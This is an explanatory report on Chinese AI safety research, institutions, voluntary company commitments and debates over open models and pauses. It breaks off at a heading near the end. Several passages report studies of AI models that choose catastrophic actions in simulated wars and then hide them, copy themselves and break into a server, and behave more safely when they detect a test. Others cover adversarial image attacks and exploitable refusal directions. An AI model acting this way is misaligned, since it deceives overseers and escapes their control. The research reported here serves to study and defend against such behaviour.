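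This probably affects what people study. Professors need publications and students need theses, so working on a new benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or a new attack on chatbots is safer than spending five years on an unusual idea that may fail. Western academics have the same incentives, but some can leave for a nonprofit.

Yang Yaodong at Peking University leads the best-known Chinese group working on alignment, or matching an AI system's aims to what people intend. Among institutions with a clear safety programme, Shanghai AI Laboratory produces the most papers, and ChinaTalk credits it with roughly one in ten of those in Concordia's database. The laboratory specialises in evaluating risks, and one of its early benchmarks, SALAD-Bench, included more than 200 questions on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological harm and psychological manipulation.

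Several groups at Tsinghua work on AI safety. Huang Minlie's group studies the safety of conversational AI, and another, with the security company RealAI, studied how doctored images could fool Google's and OpenAI's chatbots. In March 2025, a team that included Xu Wei, a colleague of Andrew Yao, published a study of AI agents making decisions in simulated wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI, the researchers ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models. Many models chose catastrophic actions without being prompted to, then tried to hide what they had done. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. However, the models may have been role-playing, and the simulations can't show how they would behave in a real war or pandemic.

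Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu studied how people can supervise work they don't understand, a problem raised by Zeng Yi's warnings about superintelligence. They proposed having people judge a critique of the work, or a critique of that critique, and so on. A reader who can't check a long proof may still be able to tell whether a specific complaint about line 12 is fair. In their experiments, people judged a critique of a critique more easily and accurately than the original answer. But the AI models they tested were poor at critiquing their own work in this way, so the method isn't ready to be used on work that people can't understand.

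Tianjin University's language-processing laboratory built OpenEval, which tests models with questions on topics such as power-seeking, awareness of being an AI and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. The categories closely match questions that Anthropic published in 2022. A model's answers about what it would do are easy to collect but are weak evidence of how it would act with access to a bank account and passwords.

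Fudan University has two teams that study AI safety. One works on language models and has studied how to remove dangerous information from a model, how to mark AI-written text invisibly, and what goes wrong when models use outside tools. The other has a background in computer security and has done the more alarming experiments, on self-replication and on models that detect when they are being tested.

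### Separate scores for help and harm

The Peking group's most influential method modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings and which Zeng expects to fail with a superintelligence. The ordinary version gives each answer a single score. This works badly for dangerous requests, because a detailed answer may be both very helpful and very harmful, while a refusal is neither. Raters who must choose the "better" answer have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves, and two raters may do so differently.

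For *Safe RLHF* (2023), the group asked its raters to compare answers on helpfulness and harmfulness separately, ignoring one when judging the other. Raters also marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm.

The researchers then trained two models on these judgements. The reward model, R, gives higher numbers to more helpful answers. The cost model, C, gives higher numbers to more harmful ones, and zero is the boundary, so unsafe answers should score above it and safe ones below. The chatbot's training then becomes a constrained problem:

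maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a user's request, y is the chatbot's answer, and E is the average over many requests and answers. The researchers choose the safety margin d, and raising it forces the average cost further below zero.

To solve this, the group used an old technique from mathematics, the Lagrange multiplier. The training program maximises

E[R(x, y)] − λ (E[C(x, y)] + d), with λ ≥ 0

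and adjusts λ as it goes along. While the chatbot's answers are too harmful on average, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once the answers are within the limit, λ falls and the program pays more attention to being helpful. With a fixed λ, an engineer would have to guess the right balance before training and would often get a chatbot that was either reckless or useless.

The group tried the method in three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Between rounds, people tried to provoke harmful answers, and the researchers added the successful requests to the training data. On the group's test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 53% to about 2.5%. Human judges and OpenAI's GPT-4 both rated the final model more helpful than the original.

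Safety and helpfulness improved together here, but the starting model behaved badly and had a lot of room to improve. The formula also has a weakness, because it limits only average harm. A chatbot could satisfy it with thousands of very safe answers and a few terrible ones, which may be tolerable for insults but not for instructions on making a weapon. The cost model is also trained on raters' judgments of harm, so it can't learn about harm they miss.

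The Peking group combined existing techniques. Engineers had long used similar constraints to stop robots from damaging themselves while learning, and Meta had trained separate helpfulness and safety scores for Llama 2 three months earlier. The group's contribution was to make safety an explicit limit with a weight that adjusts automatically, and to publish its data and code for others to use.

Its later finding is more original and less comforting. *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which won a best-paper award at a leading language-processing conference in 2025, compares a trained model to a spring. Developers train a model on a vast amount of text, then use far less data to teach it to behave well. The group found that further training on other material quickly pushes the model back towards its original behaviour. The effect is stronger in larger models. This matters most for open-weight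 models, in which Chinese companies are strong, because anyone who downloads one can train it further.

### A map of alignment

The same group led *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, released in October 2023. Its 26 authors include Gao Wen, who had warned of an intelligence explosion in 2021, and Zhu Song-Chun, who had complained in 2017 about people quoting a physicist on the end of humanity. Tse and other members of Concordia AI also contributed, along with researchers at Western universities.

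The survey gives alignment four aims, which it abbreviates as RICE:

- *Robustness* means that a system behaves well in unfamiliar situations and under attack.
- *Interpretability* means that people can understand its reasoning.
- *Controllability* means that they can direct and correct it.
- *Ethicality* means that it respects human values and social norms.

It then divides the research into two halves. "Forward alignment" covers training a system to have the right aims. This includes learning from human feedback and keeping those aims intact when conditions differ from the training data. "Backward alignment" covers what people do with a trained system. They check it by running safety tests and examining its internal workings, and they govern it through company practices, laws and international agreements. Their findings should inform the next round of training, so the two halves form a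 cycle.

The cycle is useful because it explains why training methods and safety tests depend on each other. Test results make a model safer only if someone uses them to change it, and without tests nobody knows whether the training worked. The drawback is that "alignment" becomes very broad. If it includes laws and international agreements, almost any work on AI policy is alignment research, and a country could do a lot of it without getting closer to a machine with the right aims.

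Most of the central problems in the survey, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what people wanted) and deceptive alignment (behaving well only during training), already had names in English. Concordia also sorts Chinese papers using categories from an American, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. When it did this in spring 2024, alignment was the most common category, and few papers studied the interpretability of large models.

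### Can safety keep up with capability?

In a July 2024 speech, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced the "45-degree law", which became Chinese researchers' most popular slogan. The 45-degree line represents safety and capability advancing together. Zhou accepted short-term departures from the line but wanted AI to follow it in the long run. He thought AI was then below it, with safety behind capability. He didn't want AI above it either, because caution would then hold back useful applications. Some Western researchers are more willing than he is to let safety get far ahead for a while.

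*Towards AI-45° Law*, a paper from his laboratory that December, proposed a research programme based on the slogan. It sorts safety methods into three layers: training, human intervention and self-reflection. These follow three steps in reasoning about causes that the American computer scientist Judea Pearl described: noticing that things go together, predicting the effect of an intervention, and imagining what would have happened if things had been different.

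The laboratory then tried to show that one model could move along the line. In July 2025 it released SafeWork-R1, an Alibaba model that it had trained further in several stages, using automatic checkers to reward safe, truthful and useful answers. The researchers reported an average improvement of about 46% over the original model on safety benchmarks, with no loss of general ability. This is good evidence that safety training need not make a model less capable, but it isn't evidence for a law, since other developers can train the same original model for capability alone.

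*R²AI* (September 2025), a later paper with Zhou as senior author, proposes modelling AI safety on the immune system. Safety systems would keep meeting new simulated attacks and learn from them, as a body does with germs. The paper's first paragraph cites Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme led by the British-based researcher David Dalrymple that seeks something close to mathematical proof that a system is safe. The two approaches are rather different. An immune system learns by first getting ill, but people may not be able to recover from some AI failures.

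Concordia has since scored 47 frontier models on the two axes of Zhou's graph, capability and safety, across cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Chinese models mostly have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, and The Cognitive Revolution found little disagreement about this in China. Labenz adds that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead in safeguards.

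### Green, yellow and red

The most detailed Chinese attempt to measure frontier risk is the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published in July 2025. It analyzes each risk by where people will deploy the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a chatbot with some knowledge of dangerous chemistry poses a different risk in a school than in an automated laboratory.

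The framework then sets two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line. Below the yellow line a model is in the green zone, and developers can release it and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines they should strengthen the safeguards and limit who can use it. Beyond the red line they should suspend deployment, development or both. The yellow line is meant to give early warning, because with only a red line a laboratory might not discover a dangerous ability until it had already trained a model that has it.

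*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report released with the framework, gave results in seven areas. It covered 18 models according to Concordia's newsletter, or over 20 according to Tse, including open-weight and closed models from Chinese and Western companies.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
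| Self-replication | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI systems | No red-line crossing |

No model crossed a red line in any area. The worst clear result was on persuasion, a risk that OpenAI had removed from its own list of tracked dangers three months before. The result on biology and chemistry was inconclusive because the researchers could show that models contained worrying knowledge, but not how much it would help a real person who also needed materials, equipment and skill.

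These grades are now out of date, especially the green result for cyberattacks, because much stronger models had replaced the ones tested by the time of the London dialogue in April 2026. In early 2026 the laboratory updated its report with more complex cyberattack scenarios and a newer worry, that agents may go wrong as they build up their own memories and tools.

In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. In August, after launching a new version of its testing platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In earlier tests, DeepSeek's refusal rate for harmful biological requests rose from about 11% to roughly half between two versions, Tse told The Cognitive Revolution. The newer rate was about average for the models Concordia tested.

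Shanghai AI Laboratory set the lines for these grades itself, and a small change in a yellow line can turn most of a column green. The laboratory also has no power over the companies whose models it tests. If a model reached the red zone, the framework would call for suspension, but the developer could carry on.

### Models that copy themselves and models that notice tests

In December 2024 the security researchers at Fudan reported that two openly available AI models could make working copies of themselves without human help. Critics thought the test was too easy, because the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them suitable tools, and the models didn't have to break into another computer, pay for a server or hide from anyone. The group replied in March 2025 with a larger study, in which 11 of 32 systems succeeded and a few copied themselves without explicit instructions.

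That reply deals with the complaint about instructions better than the one about defences. But Palisade Research, an American group, has since gone further. According to The Cognitive Revolution, it has shown a Chinese open-weight model breaking into another server and setting up a copy of itself there. The server was part of an experiment, so this doesn't show that a model could survive for long against people trying to find and delete it.

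Chinese researchers have also moved from testing whether a model *can* copy itself to testing whether it *would*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers work on measuring the risk in agents. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave 21 models ordinary jobs, such as keeping a busy online service running, in which making some copies was part of the work. When the pressure increased, more than half made too many by the researchers' standard. Even without any harmful intent, an agent that starts 50 copies of itself because a website is slow could be expensive and hard to stop.

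Fudan's other important study, *Evaluation Faking* (2025), began when researchers running a routine safety test happened to notice a model reasoning that it was probably being tested and then behaving more carefully. They then checked many models and found that reasoning models recognised tests 16% more often than other models. Giving a model a basic memory made it 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test, and its safety score rose by 19%.

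If models behave better when they detect that they are being observed, then published safety scores overstate how safe they are, probably most for the most capable models. This applies to the green and yellow grades from Shanghai as much as to Western tests. Anthropic and other Western developers have found the same behaviour in their own models, so it isn't peculiar to one laboratory's methods.

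### Borrowed, shared or original?

Labenz read out the titles of recent Chinese papers and matched nearly every one with a Western counterpart. *DeceptionBench* (October 2025), for example, tests models in 150 scenarios from areas like health care and economics, and checks whether rewards or pressure make them more deceptive. Apollo Research in London had been studying the same thing. Alibaba researchers combined two ideas associated with OpenAI, having AI systems debate each other and having a weak model supervise a stronger one, and found that the debates helped the weak model supervise better.

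In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of AI, where speakers named two centres, Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, as examples to follow. They credited earlier work by Apollo, Palisade and the British government's institute in their slides. The hub plans to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing. Labenz understood that its money came from neither the government nor the university, which would make it a rare exception to ChinaTalk's account of Chinese funding.

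The borrowing is therefore open, and it makes sense in a field where people build similar machines by similar methods. Chinese and foreign scientists have also agreed on research agendas, so some overlap is deliberate. It is harder to prove that two groups reached the same idea separately. At an event in Shanghai, Labenz saw a talk on confining dangerous knowledge to particular parts of a model, so that a developer could remove those parts before releasing the rest. He thought the idea had arisen independently of nearly identical work by AE Studio and Anthropic. It may have, but a paper on the underlying technique had been public since 2024, and the Shanghai group could have read it.

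Chinese safety research does differ in emphasis from work elsewhere. Chinese companies test heavily for the 31 risks in the government's chatbot standards, many of which concern forbidden or offensive content, and academic work partly reflects this focus. One benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, checks whether a model respects Chinese values such as harmony. The 2024 database already showed research shifting from toxic language and bias towards power-seeking and the misuse of chemistry and biology, but tests that officials require will still be used more widely than optional ones.

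Robots also get more attention, which fits China's industrial strengths. In November 2025 one group showed that small changes to images or instructions could make a robot's AI system fail. Five months later it published a training method that made the system harder to fool. In spring 2026 Concordia AI also reported new papers on the security of AI agents.

Interpretability was the clearest gap in 2024, but it has since narrowed. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that, in models that process both images and text, certain components react to dangerous requests before the model generates any text. A simple detector that monitors those components cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to under 5%. A team from Hong Kong, Harbin and Microsoft found that a model's tendency to refuse depends mainly on one direction in the space of its internal activity, but also on several weaker ones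 that an attacker can exploit. The weaker directions were the new finding, as Western researchers had already published the main one in 2024.

*Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (March 2026) starts from the concern that a model may comply on the surface while its internal representations remain unaligned. Labenz called the paper's statement of this concern a victory for LessWrong, the American web forum where many of these ideas first circulated. A professor he met in China, who had published a lot on AI safety, was less immersed in that culture. When asked whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, he said no and asked whether Americans really did that.

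## Who does the work of an AI safety institute in China, and what have companies promised?

Since February 2025, China has had a national counterpart to the AI safety institutes that other governments set up to test advanced AI and research its risks. It has no testers of its own, and older institutions do the testing. Companies have made safety promises, but these are voluntary.

### The missing institute

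Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which a Chinese vice minister attended. The British institute planned to test, for example, whether language models could make it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), reports that Chinese officials, by contrast, worried mostly about what chatbots said and wanted economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. China also preferred to discuss AI governance at the United Nations.

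For their October 2024 survey, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest searched public sources for government-linked institutions in China that did any of the main work of the British and American institutes: technical research and testing, safety standards, and international cooperation. CAICT (the industry ministry's think tank), Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) did all three. The standards committee TC260 wrote standards, and Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua University worked on international cooperation. Because of Peng Cheng Lab's military ties, Elmgren and Guest didn't recommend it to foreign institutes as a partner, although its director, Gao Wen, had warned about AI accidents.

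So China had most of the parts of a safety institute. The survey showed that the work existed, but it did not show that the work was good or that anyone had to submit to it. Companies took CAICT's tests partly because a high score helps sell a product.

### How CnAISDA came about

In June 2024, Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, raised the subject of a Chinese AI safety institute at BAAI's annual conference, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. A month later, the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. Different groups then seem to have competed to become the institute. Organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

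The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its organisers give the February date, and DigiChina wrote about the association on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Some accounts say June, probably because Singer and his colleagues published their history on 16 June.

It has eight founding members, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). They are Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (which Andrew Yao leads), the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID is an unusual member. It is another body under the industry ministry and coordinates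 more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, but it had done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide office support, or may represent the interests of industrial development among so many people who care about safety.

The association's best-known figures are Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, became its main public voice, although its website didn't list her. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. As of mid-2025 it had no separate staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order.

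The founding text also differs between the two languages. In English, the association wants scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while in Chinese it asks for early warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. Setting a threshold means deciding in advance how much danger is too much, so the association asks for less in Chinese.

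Three Carnegie researchers argue that a small group of well-connected scientists and policy experts built CnAISDA. On their account, these people had worried about catastrophic risks for years, saw the foreign institutes as an opportunity, and designed an organization the Party could accept. As a coalition, CnAISDA spared the government from choosing between rival institutions, and it put no new duties on Chinese companies. The government probably backed it mainly to gain a place in international talks.

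This explanation is plausible and rests on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. But people who helped to found an organisation tend to emphasise their own role, and officials were probably harder to interview. DigiChina gives more weight to diplomacy, because the other institutes had formed an international network without China. The two explanations are compatible, since scientists can push for something that the state wants for its own reasons. Huo Fupeng of the NDRC, the state planning agency, was the first official to publicly confirm the state's support, in July 2025, five months after the launch.

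### What the institutes have done since

CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. In July 2025 it ran the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where it released a new version of the companies' safety promises. At that session CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A year later the association held a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain and the United States. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on automated safety testing and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as three dangers. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is. The speakers presented their own institutions' work, so CnAISDA is still better described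 as a meeting place than a laboratory.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is a separate body, although its director, Zeng, is prominent in both. It works for the city of Beijing, which ranks as a province, and its short name, Beijing-AISI, copies the names of the foreign institutes. Singer and colleagues write that it "appears to carry out safety-relevant evaluations of Chinese models". This cautious wording does not specify which models the institute tests or whether companies let it see them before release.

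The comparison with Britain is lopsided. The British institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, according to Carnegie's 2025 figures. It is a government body with its own researchers, who also write testing software that Shanghai AI Laboratory has used. Several AI companies agreed to let it test models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. It needs the companies' consent to do this and can't block a release. In China, the internet regulator, the CAC, can block a release, but its checks mainly concern content.

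### Seventeen companies and six promises

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* of the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), the industry group that CAICT manages. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and the cloud arm of ByteDance. DeepSeek signed too, but the English translation lists it as "DeepQuest". Megvii, SenseTime and iFlytek, which the United States had put on its export blacklist over Xinjiang, also signed.

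AI companies had made safety promises at the Seoul summit seven months earlier. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to make them. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list have also made the alliance's promises. The table compares the alliance's text with the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

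| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Closest Seoul promise, May 2024 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have a safety team and a responsible leader; set "realistic" risk baselines; manage risk from development to use; take suitable measures when releasing open models | Assign responsibility inside the company; assess risk from development to use | Only the Chinese text covers open models |
| 2. Have experts attack each model before release or update; test large models' reasoning and their use in medicine, finance, law and other fields | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Chinese tests focus on reliability in ordinary work |
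| 3. Protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks | None | Chinese addition |
| 4. Test hardware and software for weaknesses; prepare for incidents | Protect unreleased models from hackers and insiders | Seoul is about theft of the model; the Chinese text is about the systems that run it |
| 5. Publish safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework; report abilities and limits; tell governments more | No framework required in China |
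| 6. Research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots; use AI for social problems | Research risks to society; use AI for the world's greatest problems | Close match |
| None | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what happens if a model reaches them | Missing in China |
| None | Don't develop or release a model whose risks can't be kept below the thresholds | Missing in China |

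The last two rows matter most because a company could keep all six Chinese promises and still release a model it had found to be dangerous, as long as it had a safety team and mentioned the danger in the documentation. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the drafters based the promises on the Seoul text, since some of the language is identical. He suggests they left out red lines because the government wanted to look welcoming to AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. He also points out that the alliance's proposals of 2019 and 2020 later contributed to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so the 2024 promises may not stay voluntary.

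The second version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), came out at the July 2025 plenary. It keeps the first five promises and adds a seventh, on international cooperation and teaching the public about AI. The sixth now asks companies to prevent the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". The new wording drops agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", the last of which was the only phrase in the original that came close to addressing loss of control. Two months later, TC260 made "preventing loss of control" a principle of its national framework.

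### What anyone has checked

CAICT followed up by asking the companies to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as examples. By July 2025, 18 companies had disclosed some information. In a January 2026 report, CAICT counted 22 signatories. The five newcomers were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE and two cybersecurity companies. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the 22.

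*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers by the same three Carnegie researchers, reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. CAICT's total adds up only if it still includes all 17 original companies, DeepSeek among them. DeepSeek may have been one of the companies that disclosed nothing, rather than one that withdrew.

The public website for the disclosures carries 43 short summaries of common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to show what any one company does. CAICT's own report uses a Chinese company, Alibaba, to illustrate basic compliance, citing its rules on personal data, content, model safety and intellectual property, but uses an American company, OpenAI, to illustrate criteria for frontier risks. CAICT also concedes that AI safety in a large company usually belongs to a single department, which has trouble getting the others to cooperate,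 so a company could keep the first promise, to have a safety team, without making that team effective.

The Seoul promises are simpler to check, because each company has to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three Chinese companies had done so by December 2025, and neither had five of the other 17 companies on the list. The paper also cites a Concordia AI survey in which three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and skill at cyberattacks without publishing the results, but that report depends on an unnamed source. If it's accurate, published results understate how much testing goes on, though unpublished tests can't reassure anyone outside the company.

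CAICT has tested some models itself. In July 2025 it graded 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable". One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models. Most of the reported results are anonymous, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, so readers can't tell which two models were rated high risk. In February 2026, according to Concordia AI, CAICT added frontier risks to its standard test.

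Concordia AI's own ratings name specific models, and they put most Chinese safeguards behind those of the leading American companies. Experts who attended the 2026 World AI Conference came away with a similar impression. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories as generally treating safety as a matter of compliance. If so, they will test for whatever the regulator requires, which makes the content of those requirements very important.

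### Planning for an AI emergency

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want the regulator to require more. Their proposal builds on China's system for handling disasters. In February 2025 the government's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI safety incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the things to monitor. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases, from prevention to rebuilding. TC260 adopted the same phases in its September 2025 guidelines for generative AI, which sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. According to Concordia AI, those guidelines don't explicitly cover frontier risks.

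The proposal would fill this gap with frontier safety policies, which the Seoul companies promised to publish. In such a policy, a company makes "if-then" commitments to take certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. People can agree on these commitments even if they disagree about how likely the danger is.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is training a model that writes software. The numbers here are invented, but the steps follow the proposal.

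- *Prevention and preparedness.* Before training ends, the company writes down a threshold. It will give the model to 25 volunteers with no security training and let another 25 use only the internet, and ask everyone to break into a practice network. If the model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points or more, the company will restrict access and guard the model more closely. It also agrees with the regulator on whom to call in an emergency, and exchanges warnings with other developers.
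- *Monitoring and early warning.* The company runs the trial. Three of the 25 people with only the internet succeed (12%), and ten of the 25 with the model do (40%). The gap is 28 points, so the precautions apply, and only vetted customers get the model. After release, the company watches for suspicious requests, and cloud providers look for signs of a model copying itself.
- *Response and rescue.* A customer's account turns out to be helping criminals to attack hospitals. The company suspends access, including its own staff's if necessary, repairs the safeguards and reports to the authorities. If the model itself were spreading, cloud providers would cut off its computing power.
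- *Recovery and reconstruction.* The company investigates without looking for someone to punish, so that people speak honestly. It finds that the volunteers had an afternoon and the criminals had three weeks. It makes the trial longer, lowers the threshold and rehearses the next emergency.

Safety policies mainly serve the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare them to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes. Their method of enforcement would add fairly little to existing requirements. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public already has to keep certain documents and test for 31 risks, so the regulator could add a safety policy to the documents and dangerous abilities to the tests. It could use the test set that Shanghai AI Laboratory has already built.

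The paper acknowledges that a policy only covers dangers somebody has thought to measure, and that companies that assess themselves may under-report. In February 2026 Anthropic, which wrote the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell short. The paper cites this as a reason to put the requirement into law. Another difficulty is that the proposal relies on registration, which doesn't cover models a company uses only internally.

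Chinese authorities have had some small-scale practice in responding to risks from AI agents. After companies and local governments began using the agent OpenClaw in early 2026, the national computer emergency centre warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies, and the industry alliance told users to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that misbehaved. The response was quick, but the problem was visible and people could switch the software off.

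### Models that nobody can recall

The Hangzhou company could suspend access because the model ran on its own servers. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) of many of their models, so anyone with the right hardware can run a copy. If one of those copies causes an emergency, the developer can't shut it down.

Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio disagreed about the safety of open models around the time of the Paris summit. Bengio has warned that publishing the weights of increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu granted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems and that they are safer than the closed systems of Western companies.

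She has a good case when the problem is a hidden fault. Researchers can test an open model without the developer's permission, look at its internal activity and retrain it to check for hidden abilities. This is especially valuable in China, where developers publish few tests of their own. But inspection is limited because the weights are billions of numbers rather than readable instructions, and developers seldom publish the training data.

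Her argument is weaker against people who mean harm. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary open-source software, the maintainers fix it and users install the new version. A criminal with a dangerous model doesn't want to replace it with a safer one. He can also train away its refusals, and Peking University's research on how quickly models revert towards their original behaviour suggests that this may take little effort. CAICT's January 2026 report is closer to Bengio's view than to Fu's on this point, warning that open release makes misuse easier and that simple safeguards on the developer's side don't carry over.

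Careless users are a problem too. CAICT gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. When people used it to run DeepSeek's model, the network connection was open by default and required no password, so strangers could reach the model, feed it false information or extract sensitive data. A company that runs its own service can fix such a mistake for all its users at once.

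Closed models have some of these problems too. Users get around their safeguards, thieves might steal the weights, and outsiders have to trust the company's account of its own tests. The balance between benefit and risk depends on what the model can do. If it adds little to what a search engine offers, the benefits of inspection probably outweigh the risk. But if it could guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid, a single malicious user could carry one out, whatever the benefits of inspection.

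Chinese institutions have been vague about where that point lies. The companies' first promise calls for "appropriate" measures when they release open models but gives no example. The action plan from the 2025 World AI Conference proposed a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source developers, but named nobody to write them. Commercial interests also favor openness. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that praises Chinese regulation for being friendly to openness.

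A developer can offer a model through its own servers before publishing the weights. This lets the company watch how people use the model and withdraw it if necessary. Once the weights are public, it can no longer withdraw the model. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

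## Do Chinese experts want AI development slowed?

The safety promises Chinese companies have made do not limit how fast they can build their next models. Few Chinese experts have publicly objected to that. Many more want AI regulated, and a handful want work on superintelligence stopped.

Regulation, a slowdown and a ban on superintelligence are different demands, though people often confuse them. Regulation sets conditions on how companies build or sell AI, but the technology can keep improving as fast as before. A slowdown or pause delays more capable systems for a time. A ban on superintelligence forbids one kind of system until people know how to control it, and leaves ordinary AI alone.

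In practice, regulating AI can also slow it. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. This delayed the release of products, but the companies could still train models.

### The six-month letter

In late March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. It did not ask for a pause on other AI work.

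Zeng Yi signed the letter calling for a pause, according to MIRI, and so did Huang Tiejun. *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted by Communications Today, names several less famous signatories. Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University thought that people had only "a couple of years" before AI outgrew them, and that they couldn't simply pray for a smarter AI to have compassion. Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology wanted big companies to coordinate their work on language models and worried about jobs, though he didn't agree with everything in the letter. Alfonso Ngan was concerned with a problem at his own university in Hong Kong, which was asking students not to use ChatGPT for a semester so that it could work out what to do about homework.

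So a signature didn't always mean fear of losing control of AI. Of these three, only Cai gave that reason.

The best-known opponent of slowing AI development was Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360. In Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), he argued that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". He expected Chinese companies to need about two years to reach GPT-4's level, so he thought it was too early for them to worry. Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, objected on principle because he thought nobody should halt technological progress.

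Zhou's position is a little odd given his own interests. If he was right about the two years, the letter's six-month pause would have stopped OpenAI while 360 and its Chinese competitors carried on, because the pause applied only above a fixed level of capability and none of them was close to it.

The pause letter restrained nobody. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found that work on advanced AI was still moving ahead rapidly, although the letter had made it more normal to voice deep fears about the technology.

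### What the surveys asked

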